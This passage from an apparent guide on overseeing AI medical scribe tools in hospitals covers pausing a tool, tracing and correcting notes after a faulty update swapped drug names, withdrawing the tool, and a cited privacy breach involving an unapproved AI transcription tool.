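The lead should be able to pause the tool without anyone's approval, because waiting for the executive who bought it may delay the pause by weeks. Clinicians must also be able to work without the scribe, which means keeping the old templates and lengthening appointments if managers have shortened them.

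After a tool is paused, clinicians still have to correct any faulty notes they have already signed. Suppose an update began to swap drug names two weeks before anyone noticed. If 100 doctors each sign 20 notes a week, 4,000 notes could be affected. That is too many to reread quickly, but staff can use the version number to find them and compare the drugs in each note with the prescriptions. Clinicians then correct the notes that don't match and phone the patients who may be at risk. The lead should also ask the vendor at once to stop deleting recordings from that period, since they may be the only evidence of what was said.

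Permanent withdrawal makes sense if the vendor can't fix a serious fault within a fixed period, such as 60 days, or if a second pause follows within a year. A single department can also withdraw, as Boyer's colleagues might wish to. Before the contract ends, the hospital should export the audit logs and get written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the remaining recordings.

It also has to close every account. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a September 2024 privacy breach at a hospital where a former staff member had used an unapproved AI transcription tool. The tool recorded patients' information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.
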